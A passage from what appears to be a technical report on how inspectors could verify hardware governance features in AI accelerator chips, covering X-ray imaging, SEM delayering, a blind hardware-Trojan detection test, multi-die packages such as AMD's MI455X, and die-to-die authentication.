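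Laminography tilts a flat sample in the beam, so there is no need to cut out a tiny piece. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues used it on a chip made with a 16 nm process (*Chip Scan*, 2020). They surveyed an area of 300 by 300 µm at 500 nm resolution in 30 hours, then imaged a circle 40 µm across at 19 nm resolution in 60 hours. The connections in the lowest metal layer matched the GDSII file. To test automatic comparison, they put a false wiring pattern into a copy of the file, and the software found the mismatch.

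One of Petrie's security blocks would fit inside that 40 µm circle, but a resolution of 19 nm is too coarse to separate the finest wires in a 5 nm process, which are about 30 nm apart from centre to centre. Scanning a whole die would take far too long. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), researchers scanned a piece of a 16 nm chip measuring 25 by 93 by 4 µm in 12.5 hours. At that rate, a 26 by 33 mm die would take about 520 years. At 4 nm resolution, scanning the die's circuitry to a depth of 5 µm would take about 150,000 years at the 14,000 resolution elements per second that Aidukas and colleagues achieved.

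Holler and colleagues predicted that better sources and optics could together provide 10,000 times as much usable X-ray light, enough to image a square millimetre at 50 nm in under 30 hours. At that rate, a whole accelerator die would still take nearly three years, and the resolution would be too coarse for its smallest wires. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection and propose using the regular, layered structure of chips to collect less data.

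The equipment is also scarce. These scans need a synchrotron, a building-sized particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. More than a dozen suitable machines exist, but Junjing Deng of Argonne National Laboratory told the journal *Engineering* that one may not always be accessible. A laboratory alternative, the modified electron microscope, is improving. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues used one to scan about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a chip in just over ten hours, and say that under two hours would have given similar quality (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). The resolution of 75 to 80 nm was enough to distinguish the 160 nm wires of that older chip, but they had thinned the sample to six circuit layers.

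An accelerator would be unlikely to go back on sale after X-ray imaging, although researchers often call the method non-destructive. The laminography instrument takes chips up to 12 mm on a side, and a full-thickness die would absorb more than 99.9% of X-rays at the energy used in the 2022 scan. An inspector would therefore have to remove the die from its package, cut it and thin it, and the radiation could damage its transistors. Unlike delayering, X-ray imaging leaves the imaged circuitry in place, so two rival states that disagreed about a result could each scan the same piece.

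Huang notes that neither infrared imaging nor ptychography can show changes in doping. But Holler and colleagues suggest that X-ray fluorescence, measured in the same microscope, could detect the implanted atoms.

The times below are for a 26 by 33 mm die unless the table gives a smaller area. The infrared and magnetic imaging times are estimates from smaller tests.

| Method | Finest detail | Time per chip | Area covered | Claims supported |
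|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power measurement | None, one reading for the whole chip | Seconds to minutes | Whole chip | Feature present, if the inspector can switch it on; cores stop when the licence expires; units alike, except for small changes |
| Infrared (IRIS) | About 1 µm | Minutes to about 3 hours | Whole die, unless metal blocks the view | Feature has the right size and position; no large additions; units alike at that scale |
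| Quantum diamond microscope | 5–10 µm on exposed wiring, much coarser through the silicon | 1–5 hours for one pass | Whole die in 63 images | Feature draws current in the right place; units alike |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nm on a cut-out piece, 19 nm on a flat chip | 60 hours for a circle 40 µm across at 19 nm | A tiny part of the die | Feature present and correctly wired; nothing added within the area scanned |

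## Taking sampled chips apart and imaging them

An inspector has to destroy the chip to see individual gates and wires over more than a tiny area. Fonseca and colleagues note that the industry has no good in-house way to image details below 500 nm quickly without damage, and a simple gate in a 5 nm process is smaller than that. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) can resolve details of about a nanometre. It sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and measures how many come back from each point. But the electrons barely penetrate the surface, so the laboratory first has to remove everything covering the layer it wants to see.

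*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that chip companies already take chips apart and image them to find out why they failed and to collect evidence for intellectual-property lawsuits. Their laboratories can often concentrate on one defect or circuit, whereas an inspector may have to compare millions of gates with a layout file.

### Exposing the gates and wires

Before anyone opens the package, the inspector should repeat the electrical tests and record the chip's power and delay fingerprint, which can serve as a golden reference if the chip passes.

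The laboratory then removes the package, mechanically or with chemicals, and photographs the bare die. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse engineering, describes cutting a cross-section at this point to identify the layers' materials and measure their dimensions. The laboratory uses these measurements to decide how much material to remove later. The cut ruins the circuitry around it, so it makes sense to use a spare chip of the same design. A die may also crack when it comes off its base, and a photograph will usually show this.

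The laboratory can reach the transistors more quickly from the back, by grinding and etching away the bulk silicon until the undersides of the standard cells are exposed. It then has only one layer to image. In Courbon's (2019) comparison of four techniques, single-layer imaging was the cheapest and could cover the whole surface of a die. Working from the back also suits accelerators, because their dies are mounted face down and the back is already on top. On chips with backside power delivery, the laboratory would also have to strip off the power wiring.

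An image taken from the back of the die shows which cells it contains but not how the wiring connects them, so it would not reveal that a wiring mask had been altered.

To check the wiring, the laboratory has to delayer the die from the front, polishing or etching away one level at a time and imaging each one. The lowest levels are only a few tens of nanometres thick, while an accelerator die is up to 33 mm long. Keeping the surface flat to that precision is like keeping a kilometre of road flat to within a millimetre or so. If the polishing is uneven, shapes from two different levels appear in the same image. If the laboratory polishes too far before taking the image, it can't put the metal back and needs another chip from the same lot. Polishing a small window over the governance feature is easier than keeping the whole die flat.

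### From pictures to a list of differences

The SEM photographs the exposed layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, often thousands. Software matches details in the overlaps to stitch the tiles into one large picture. It must then align the picture with the layout file, accounting for the fact that a view from the back is a mirror image.

Small stitching errors add up over a long row of tiles. In 2023, a German and Belgian team (results below) found that its stitched pictures were slightly trapezoidal, so shifting, rotating and scaling could not fully correct them. An inspector can spot this error by drawing each cell's registered outline over the picture. The outlines fit at one edge and gradually drift off the cells towards the other. The team fixed it with a perspective correction, the kind that straightens a photograph of a building taken at an angle.

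Once the outlines fit, the software crops each cell from the image and checks whether it looks like other cells of the same type. To find replaced cells, it compares each cell with a reference image for its registered type. Bright dots in the image mark vias, the small vertical connections between layers. A filler cell only occupies space between logic cells and should have no vias, so dots in its position suggest that somebody has added a logic cell there.

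Dirt and noise cause errors at this stage. A speck of dust can hide a cell or look like a via, which usually causes a false alarm that a person can dismiss by checking the image. Noise can also blur the difference between two types of cell, so that the software accepts a cell that has been swapped for another type. This error is more serious because the inspector can't tell from the results that it has happened.

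For wiring layers, the software traces the outline of each piece of metal and subtracts the registered shapes, leaving only the differences. The inspector should use the foundry's final layout, because the dummy shapes added after tape-out would otherwise show up as thousands of harmless differences.

### A blind test on four chips

The trapezoidal pictures came from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran one of the few public tests of the procedure on complete chips. They tested chips made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the layout files and the silicon. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead. This made no difference to the searchers, because the chip and the file disagreed either way.

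Each file contained ten changes at random positions. Four made it look as if somebody had put a logic cell where the design had a filler, and six as if somebody had swapped one logic cell for another of the same size. The rest of the team searched without knowing what had changed or where. They thinned each chip from the back with a computer-controlled mill, etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, and imaged the cells with an SEM.

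| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the layout | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
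| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 30 at the three larger nodes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Finding all 30 is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that misses 9% of changes would still find all 30 about 6% of the time.

There were 517 false alarms. Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports about 500 in more than 1.5 million standard cells, or roughly one in 3,000. The table's 3.4 million cells presumably include filler cells. The rate varied widely between chips, with six false alarms at 65 nm and 360 at 28 nm. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a hair or a single speck could cover a whole row of cells.

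Some of these errors are avoidable. The researchers suggested working in a clean room and using an SEM designed for imaging chips. They also published their pictures and altered files as *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* so that other groups could try to do better.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues did so in 2026, using the same pictures but a different way of comparing cells. Their software reduces each cell to the positions of its vias. It lines up 50 examples of each cell type and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes the effect of dust and noise on any single example. It then flags any cell that fits another type's pattern clearly better than the pattern for its registered type.

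This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier study had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Comparing whole pictures works better on images like those, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

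Puschner's team had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a hostile manufacturer would choose those that are hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all the cells of equal width in the four libraries. In every library, they found cells with different functions that looked identical or nearly identical from the back. The 28 nm library had five pairs with the same via pattern. In simulated swaps between these cells, the new method missed a large share of the replacements, though it had missed none in the original test.

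A better microscope would not necessarily help, because these cells have their vias in the same places. Delayering from the front would distinguish some pairs, but others also have their contacts in identical positions. The problem may get worse in newer processes. On a scale where 1 means identical via patterns, the average similarity between two cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue, though they had only one 28 nm library.

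The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it early enough. Designers can tell their software not to use particular cells. When the researchers excluded all five pairs, which comprised nine types of cell, from a small processor, its area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. The foundry would still have the excluded cells in its library, but the finished design would contain no cells that they could replace unnoticed. A registration scheme could make this exclusion a condition of approval, at least for the governance feature. An inspector with access to the foundry's cell layouts could check for such pairs without a microscope, and would need to do so only once per library.

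Ordinary SEM images would probably miss changes in doping too. Dorschel and colleagues cite electron-microscopy methods that make doping visible, but they expect that using these methods evenly across a whole die would be costly and difficult.

### Scaling up to an accelerator

At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a governance feature with a million cells would produce about 330 false alarms. An analyst who spent a minute on each would finish in a day. A die with a billion cells would produce about 330,000, which would take the analyst 5,500 hours, or nearly three working years. The new method's rate at 28 nm, about one in 16,000, would cut this to roughly 62,000 false alarms and 1,000 hours, if the method did as well on a much newer process.

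Microscope time is a bigger obstacle. Smaller features need smaller pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels. University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times ranging from minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the settings, for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm. The estimates below are for a single layer. They assume that the beam spends 2 microseconds on each pixel, which is faster than any of the settings in the lecture, and that each pixel takes up one byte. The 4 mm² column is for the security blocks that Petrie proposed, which would take up 0.5% of an H100's area.

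| Pixel width | 1 mm² | Feature of 4 mm² | Whole die, 858 mm² | Data for the whole die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 22 hours | 4 days | 2.2 years | 34 terabytes |
| 2 nm | 6 days | 23 days | 14 years | 215 terabytes |
| 1 nm | 23 days | 93 days | 54 years | 858 terabytes |

Overlapping the tiles by 10% increases these times by nearly a quarter. The 28 nm chip took about 37 hours per square millimetre, so the top row is realistic for a process of that age. A 5 nm process packs its finest wires about three times as closely, so imaging it would probably need pixels of around 2 nm. Nobody seems to have published a comparable blind test on a chip at 7 nm or below, so the times and detection rates for current accelerators are extrapolations.

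Laboratories rarely publish their prices, but if an hour on the microscope costs $100, imaging one layer of the feature at 2 nm per pixel would cost about $55,000, and imaging one layer of the whole die about $12 million. The upper wiring levels have much larger shapes, so imaging them adds little to the total. If five layers need the finest pixels, examining the feature would take nearly four months on one microscope and cost about $280,000, excluding the polishing, the analysts and the chip.

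### Checking the feature and its connections first

Given those numbers, an inspector has to image the governance feature first and may never image most of the die. The laboratory can use the registered layout to find where to polish. If the feature consists of thousands of small blocks spread across the die, as Petrie proposes, the laboratory can image each block in turn with a few tiles.

The inspector should check the feature's connections as carefully as the feature itself. This means following each wire from the licence module to the cores it controls, and examining the gates at the far end to make sure that nothing else can switch the cores on. If one wire ran to each of an H100's 132 processor blocks and the wires averaged 10 mm, strips 5 µm wide along all of them would cover 6.6 mm². Long wires normally run in the upper levels, where 10 nm pixels should be fine enough, so imaging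 the strips on one level would take about a day and a half. The signals also pass through amplifying gates, which the inspector would have to check at the transistor level.

The laboratory should next image the permanent memory that holds the start-up code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the code that measures a chip's firmware also measures itself, so malicious start-up code could report a false result. Attestation alone can't rule this out. In many chips, the presence or absence of a transistor or contact sets each bit of this memory, so a laboratory can read the code from the images and compare it with the registered version.

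If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that the circuit is present in that chip and connected as registered. But the rest of the die remains unchecked, and circuitry added there could tamper with the module's clock or power supply, or send commands to the cores by a route that begins outside the imaged area. Much of that circuitry would have to connect to the feature or to the gates beside the cores, so the images should extend a little beyond them. The images could still miss a Trojan that does its damage elsewhere, for instance by leaking the key that signs location replies.

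An inspector can reduce this gap by also imaging part of the rest of the die, choosing a different part for each sampled chip and keeping the choice secret until the chip arrives. Adding 4 mm² per chip would roughly double the work. Fifty chips would then together cover a little under a quarter of the die, which might be enough to worry a manufacturer who had put the same Trojan in every chip. It would worry a manufacturer who had altered only a few lots far less.

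### Rebuilding the netlist without a layout

Sometimes the inspector has no layout to compare with, perhaps because the manufacturer refuses to open the deposited file or the chip turned up unregistered in a data centre. If a golden chip is available, the laboratory can image both chips and compare the pictures directly, as the University of Florida lecture describes. Otherwise it has to rebuild the netlist from the images.

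*SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual sequence. The laboratory images every layer, and software stitches the images of each layer together and aligns the layers. The software then segments the images by labeling each pixel as part of a wire, a via or the surrounding insulation. It identifies the gates by matching parts of the image to a library of known cells, or by finding individual transistors and working out what each group computes. Tracing the wires between the gates gives a netlist.

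Segmentation errors cause errors in the netlist. A dark speck across a wire becomes a break, and a bright smear between two wires becomes a short circuit. A false break in the "licence OK" wire would look the same as a deliberate cut. Even if the software got 99.9% of connections right, a block with three million connections would contain 3,000 errors. An inspector who had a registered layout could check each one against it, but otherwise would have to look at the images again or take apart another chip.

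Deep-learning programs have improved on older image-processing methods, but accurate segmentation is still difficult, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). Images differ with the microscope and its settings, so a program trained on one laboratory's images may do badly on another's. Training data is also limited because companies keep their layouts confidential, so some researchers generate artificial SEM images from layout files. *SAMSEM* (2026) instead adapts a general-purpose image model to trace metal wires, using images from 14 different chips. According to the paper, wires on modern chips are so close together that software may join two that don't touch, and netlist recovery can tolerate very few such mistakes.

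The inspector has to find the licence module in the netlist, which would be hard even if the netlist were perfect, because its gates and wires would have no names. *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020) reports a promising example, in which researchers recovered a design from a physical chip, divided its gates into blocks and identified the one that performed elliptic-curve cryptography. A module that verifies signed licences might well contain a similar block. Finding one would support the claim that the licence circuit is present, but the inspector would still have to work out what the surrounding logic does without a specification.

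### Whether it can be fast enough for a treaty

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that an inspector could in principle delayer and image chips much faster by examining only certain components, such as a known security module, and by doing more of the work in parallel. Delayering might otherwise be too slow to detect hardware Trojans in time, since a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. A laboratory could take several copies of a chip, stop at a different layer in each, and image all the layers at once. It could also process several sampled chips together or use many electron beams on the same layer. Machines that write photomasks already have as many as 260,000 beams, though they draw patterns instead of imaging them. These methods would require more equipment, some of it more sophisticated, and would destroy more chips. The paper describes the expense as significant.

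Under the assumptions used above, imaging one layer of a 4 mm² feature at 2 nm per pixel would take about 23 days with one beam. Imaging every layer in parallel, each on a separate copy of the chip, would take about as long. Ten beams per layer would cut this to between two and three days. One layer of a whole die would take 50 days even with 100 beams. The paper mainly concerns AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so an answer about the feature within a few weeks could still be useful.

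Using a different copy for each layer assumes that the copies are identical, which is one of the things the inspector is trying to establish. This is a serious drawback against a state-backed maker. Suppose 1% of the chips in a run have two altered wiring layers, and a laboratory takes 20 chips at random and examines a different layer in each. It can find the alteration only if one of the two chips examined at those layers is altered, and the chance of that is about 2%. Examining both layers in all 20 chips would raise the chance to about 18%. Taking all the copies from one wafer would avoid most of the problem, because dies on a wafer normally go through the same masks. But the inspector would then have examined only one wafer, and would need reliable records of where each die came from.

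The software is also unfinished, and the paper lists checking a scanned layout against the chip's design code as an open research problem. The check is easier if the inspector has already linked a registered layout to the code, because the laboratory then only has to match its images to that layout. Rebuilding the layout from the code would be expensive and might not give the same result twice, since modern design software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single chip. It would therefore be sensible for a treaty to settle the registration rules and fund trials on current chips well before anyone has to rely on the results.

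## Packages that hold several dies

Each of the 1,000,000 accelerators in the illustrative run has one main die in its package, as Nvidia's H100 does. Many newer accelerators divide their logic among several dies, because small dies lose less silicon to defects and the designer can reserve the most expensive process for the parts that need it. An inspector may therefore find a perfect licence module on one die while another die in the same package runs without it.

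### How a current accelerator goes together

Packagers combine dies in two ways. In 2.5D assembly, they mount dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. In 3D assembly, they stack dies, and connections called through-silicon vias carry signals through the lower dies.

The Instinct MI455X, from the American chip designer AMD, uses both. AMD said in July 2026 that the servers built around it were in full production, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). The white paper from AMD gives a total of 320 billion transistors and lists these parts:

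| Part | Number | Maker and process | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 8 | TSMC, 2 nm | Arithmetic |
| Fabric and cache die | 2 | TSMC, 3 nm | Connects the other dies; holds cache and memory controllers |
| Input-output (I/O) die | 2 | TSMC, 3 nm | Links to the processor, the network and other accelerators |
| HBM4 memory stack | 12 | Samsung and possibly others | Main memory |

Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* explains that four compute dies sit on each fabric die. Hybrid bonding joins them by fusing flat copper pads on the two surfaces, without solder. The fabric dies, I/O dies and memory stacks lie side by side. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* adds that small silicon bridges connect adjacent components, so AMD doesn't need one interposer large enough for them all. Nvidia does not stack its compute dies on other dies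 in this way, even in its Rubin generation.

Each memory stack also contains logic. Samsung builds its stacks on a base die made in a 4 nm logic process. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Samsung ink memory supply memorandum for EPYC and Instinct products* calls Samsung a primary supplier, so AMD may also buy from others. If each stack has twelve memory dies, as the article predicts, the 12 stacks contain 156 dies, including the base dies. The 12 other logic dies bring the package's total to 168, not counting the bridges.

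### Where the governance feature could sit

The designer could put the feature on any of these dies or outside the package, but places that are easier to inspect also tend to be easier to bypass.

A feature on the compute dies is hard to bypass. Petrie and Aarne point out that signals are harder to tamper with when they stay within the main chip, and that a maker can't easily leave the feature out of some units when the feature shares a mask with the cores. But the inspector then has to examine eight dies per package, all made in TSMC's finest process.

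The fabric dies are also a good place for a licence gate, because each compute die reaches memory and the outside world through the fabric die beneath it. A gate there could cut the cores off from both. But the compute dies cover the fabric die, so an inspector has to examine it before assembly or grind away whatever is on top.

The I/O dies are well suited to location verification because every reply to a timing server leaves through one of them, but they would be a poor place for a usage meter, which has to count arithmetic rather than traffic. Petrie suggests putting some security blocks in the logic layers of the memory stacks, where an attacker would struggle to reach them. This would also make the blocks hard to inspect, and every memory supplier would have to add them to its own design.

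A separate security die could use an older process and a published design. If it measured 10 mm² and used a 28 nm process, one microscope with 5 nm pixels could image a layer in about nine days. Imaging one layer of a whole accelerator die at 2 nm per pixel would take about 14 years. But small dies are also cheap to replace. More than 6,000 of them fit on a wafer, so a state that wanted 10,000 unrestricted accelerators could make all the fake security dies on two wafers, compared with 167 wafers if the feature were on a large main die.

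The board that carries the package is the simplest place to add hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Opening the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that retrofitted parts are easier to disconnect from the accelerator but quicker to introduce. They estimate that hardware integrated into new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development.

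| Location | Number per MI455X | Inspection | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 8 | Hard, because of the fine process | Hard; needs altered compute dies |
| Fabric and cache die | 2 | Manageable before assembly, hard afterwards | Hard; needs altered fabric dies |
| I/O die | 2 | Easier, because no other die covers it | Moderate; needs altered I/O dies, but the compute dies can stay the same |
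| Memory base die | 12 | Very hard after stacking | Hard, if the cores depend on it |
| Separate security die | 1, if added | Easy | Easy, unless the compute dies check its answers |
| Module board | 1 | Easiest | Easiest, unless a secure enclosure protects it |

The fabric die looks like the best compromise for an operating licence on a product built like this one, if inspectors can access the dies before assembly. On a package without stacked logic, the compute die would be the natural choice.

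### What can go wrong between dies

A separate security die can match its registered layout, pass its self-test and sign a correct attestation even though the licence has no effect. The die's "run" signal has to cross the package to the compute dies, whose circuitry might not use it, or a bridge might connect their input to the supply voltage instead. Examining the security die would not reveal either problem. The golden design therefore has to include the interposer or bridges, and the software that searches for ways around the licence has to treat the whole package as one circuit.

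Someone could also replace a die with another version, which needs only the same size and connection points. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which includes die substitution among the attacks that nobody can patch after deployment. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues avoid relying on the chips by tapping the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. That gives an auditor a record to check against declared work, but it wouldn't stop an unlicensed chip from running.

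Packages can differ even when no part has been substituted. *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026) describes the MI450X, a variant with less memory. The register needs a separate parts list for each such product, including every approved revision of every die, so that an inspector can tell a cheaper model from a tampered one.

Mixing dies from different lots in one package is harder to deal with. The twelve logic dies in an MI455X could come from twelve different lots, and the memory comes from another firm's factories. A clean package is evidence about the dies inside it and the lots they came from, but it isn't evidence about a bad lot of compute dies that went into other packages. An inspector therefore has to sample each type of die separately, as well as the finished packages.

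Small doubts about each die also add up. If each of four dies is independently unaltered with probability 0.999, the package is clean with probability

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996.

In a run of 1,000,000 such packages, about 4,000 would contain at least one altered die. With twelve logic dies per package, the probability that none is altered falls to 0.988, and the number of affected packages rises to about 11,900. To be 99.9% sure that all twelve dies are unaltered, the inspector would need a probability of about 0.99992 for each die.

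Dies in one package may not be independent, because a cheating packager would choose them together. For the four-die package, the probability that all four are unaltered is between 0.996, if altered dies never share a package, and 0.999, if they always do. Whether the dies are independent therefore makes little difference to the worst case, but grouping altered dies makes them much harder to find. Suppose 1% of all compute dies are altered and each package has eight. If a careless maker scatters the altered dies at random, 7.7% of packages will contain at least one, but only 1% will if a state puts them all together to get fully unrestricted accelerators.

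Even one altered die could be useful, because AMD lets the owner split an MI455X into up to eight partitions with one compute die in each. A single unrestricted die might therefore serve as a small accelerator.

### Inspecting before, during and after assembly

The inspector should start while the dies are still separate and none blocks the view of another. Laboratories can then image samples of each logic die with the methods used for single dies. They should also sample the interposer or bridges, and the memory base dies before they are stacked. An interposer has only a few layers of comparatively coarse wiring, so checking all of it is far quicker than checking a logic die.

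During assembly, the packager should record which dies go into which package, identifying each logic die by its wafer and its position on that wafer, and each memory stack by its serial number. That makes 24 entries per MI455X, or 24 million for a run of 1,000,000. SEMI reports a similar proposal by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD that every major step from wafer to package should leave a secure record that others can query. The inspector can compare the number of dies packaged with the number that passed the wafer test. A million packages need eight million compute dies, and any others that passed should be in stock or on a scrap list.

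Samuel (2026), in *Why Does Every Chiplet Supply Chain Need a Chain of Custody?*, writes that one package may combine dies from different foundries, and that a specialist packager may assemble it while another company loads the keys. Samuel recommends that each die leave its factory locked and with its own identity. The tester can then read that identity after assembly and compare it with the packager's record.

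### Testing a die through its neighbours

Once the package is sealed, most of its dies have no test pins of their own. IEEE's *Standard for Test Access Architecture for Three-Dimensional Stacked Integrated Circuits* (2019), or IEEE 1838, provides a way to reach them. It covers testing the circuitry inside each die and the connections between dies, from before stacking until the package is on a board.

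Siemens' *Efficient and effective DFT for 3D stacked die* (2022) describes how a tester reaches the dies in a stack. Each die has a primary test port, which is basically a JTAG port with an extra register. That register controls secondary ports, which connect to the primary ports of other dies, so the tester can send an instruction into the first die and on up the stack. New Electronics' *Standard allows stacked dies in 3D ICs to connect with test equipment* describes the other main element, a "wrapper" of scan chains around the boundary of each die, and an optional parallel port for moving large amounts of test data.

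The wrappers let an inspector test a licence gate that spans two dies:

1. Set "run" to 0 in the wrapper of the die that holds the licence module, and read what arrives at the compute die's wrapper. Repeat with 1. This tests the connection.
2. Set the compute die's "run" input to 0 directly, request a start, and check that the cores stay off. This tests whether the cores depend on the signal.
3. Return both dies to normal operation and let a real licence expire.

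On the MI455X, the inspector could repeat the expiry test in each of the eight partitions to catch any compute die that keeps running even if another stops correctly.

Commands for an upper die pass through the die below, so a dishonest maker could alter the lower die to intercept them and return the expected answers. Comparing the answers with those the upper die gave before stacking wouldn't help, because the lower die could store a copy of those earlier answers. An inspector who suspects this has to take the package apart.

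IEEE 1838 was written mainly for vertical stacks. IEEE has authorised work on an amendment, P1838a, for testing the external connections of multi-die assemblies, including 2.5D packages. Compliance is voluntary, so a law or treaty that relied on this kind of access would have to require it for every logic die.

### Looking inside a sealed package

X-ray computed tomography, which works like a medical CT scan, can show how many dies a package contains, where they are and how the larger connections run. This should expose a missing security die or an extra one.

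The resolution of X-ray inspection is far too coarse to show a chip's circuits. In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned Nvidia's P100, an older accelerator in a 2.5D package. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, they could see the solder bumps and the vias through the interposer, but not the interposer's fine wiring. They recommend that a feature be two to three times as large as the resolution if it is to be examined for defects, or 1.4 to 2.1 µm for that scan.

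X-ray images taken on a production line would be coarser. Yahyaei and colleagues simulated a production line with ten one-second exposures and a resolution of about 7 µm, so features would need to measure 14 to 21 µm to be resolved. The microbumps in their model were 12 to 27 µm high, so the smaller ones would not be resolved. Large packages reduce the resolution further because they need more room to turn, so they must sit farther from the X-ray source.

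X-rays may also damage the package. In *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), researchers looking for a short circuit in a packaged iPhone processor left X-ray tomography until last and classed it as destructive because of the radiation. An inspector could also leave it until last, and scan only packages that a laboratory will take apart anyway.

In acoustic microscopy, the operator puts the package in water, sends in short pulses of ultrasound and times the echoes from each boundary between materials. Sound reflects almost completely from air, so even a very thin gap shows up. This helps find dies that have come loose, and may reveal one that somebody has removed and reattached. The method can't show wiring. At 100 MHz, the wavelength in water is about 15 µm, and the finest detail it can resolve in a real package is usually tens of micrometres across. Higher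 frequencies give sharper images but don't penetrate as far.

Several of these methods fail on hybrid-bonded dies. The copper pads are usually less than 10 µm apart, too close for a production-line scan, and there are no solder bumps to look for. Infrared light can pass through the back of a face-down compute die, but the die's metal wiring blocks the view of the fabric die underneath. The base die of a memory stack is even harder to see because it sits beneath twelve memory dies, which also have metal wiring.

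| Method | Finest detail | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 1838 test | None; it reads signals | Connections between dies and responses inside them | Additions that stay inactive; false answers from a lower die |
| Infrared imaging | About 1 µm | Large blocks on the uppermost dies | Fabric dies and memory base dies |
| X-ray tomography, laboratory | 0.7 µm on a P100 | Die positions, bumps and vias | Fine interposer wiring; all logic |
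| X-ray tomography, production line | About 7 µm (simulated) | Missing or extra dies; larger bumps | Hybrid bonds and small microbumps |
| Acoustic microscopy | Tens of micrometres | Gaps and loose dies | All wiring and logic |
| Taking the package apart, then SEM | About 1 nm | Gates and wires | Anything the laboratory grinds away before imaging it |

The laboratory therefore has to take some packages apart. Heat can release soldered dies, but hybrid-bonded dies don't separate cleanly. To reach a fabric die, the laboratory has to grind through the four compute dies above it, imaging them on the way down if it wants to check them too. Examining a different die in each of several packages may be simpler, but this works only if the packages are alike. The main purpose at this stage is to check whether the packaged dies match those sampled before assembly, so examining a few well-chosen areas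 on each die may be enough.

### Dies that authenticate one another

Cryptographic binding makes it harder to swap a die after inspection. Each die holds a secret key, and during final test the packager stores the identities of approved partner dies in each die's fuses. At start-up, one die checks another by having it sign a random number, as an inspector does in attestation. If the check fails, the package doesn't start. AMD says the MI455X has a root of trust and supports SPDM, an industry standard for messages of this kind. AMD's white paper doesn't specify which die holds the root of trust or whether the dies authenticate one another.

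As with attestation, a valid signature proves only that something with the right key answered. If a manufacturer alters a compute die and gives it a genuine key, the die can pass the check and then run without a licence. If the altered die does the checking, it can approve any partner. An altered die without a key might forward the random number to a genuine die elsewhere and return that die's signature, although a strict time limit would make this difficult.

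Several designs avoid relying on a single checking die. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) objects that existing schemes, including those with a dedicated security die, assume the packager is honest. Its design uses multi-party computation, in which several participants calculate a result together without revealing their secrets to one another. *AuthenTree* (2025) also divides the check among several dies, and reports that this adds as little as 0.48% in area and less than a microsecond of delay. *InterPUF* (2026) puts the identifying circuits in the interposer and derives each identity from tiny manufacturing differences in signal delay, which are hard to copy. Its evidence so far comes from a circuit design and simulations.

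These schemes are most useful when the dies come from firms that don't trust each other. If one die is compromised, the others may still be able to reject an impostor. The schemes offer much less protection when one state controls the designer, the foundry and the packager, because that state can alter every die involved in the check.

*An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) assumes that the dies may contain Trojans. Its design routes all communication between them through security circuits in the interposer, so a compromised die can't reach shared memory unless those circuits allow it. The die could still compute with data it already held, but an AI accelerator that can't reach its main memory is of little use. The fabric dies in an MI455X occupy a similar position. If they enforced the licence, an inspector could concentrate on two dies instead of twelve, examine samples of them closely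 before assembly, and use binding to ensure nobody replaced them later.

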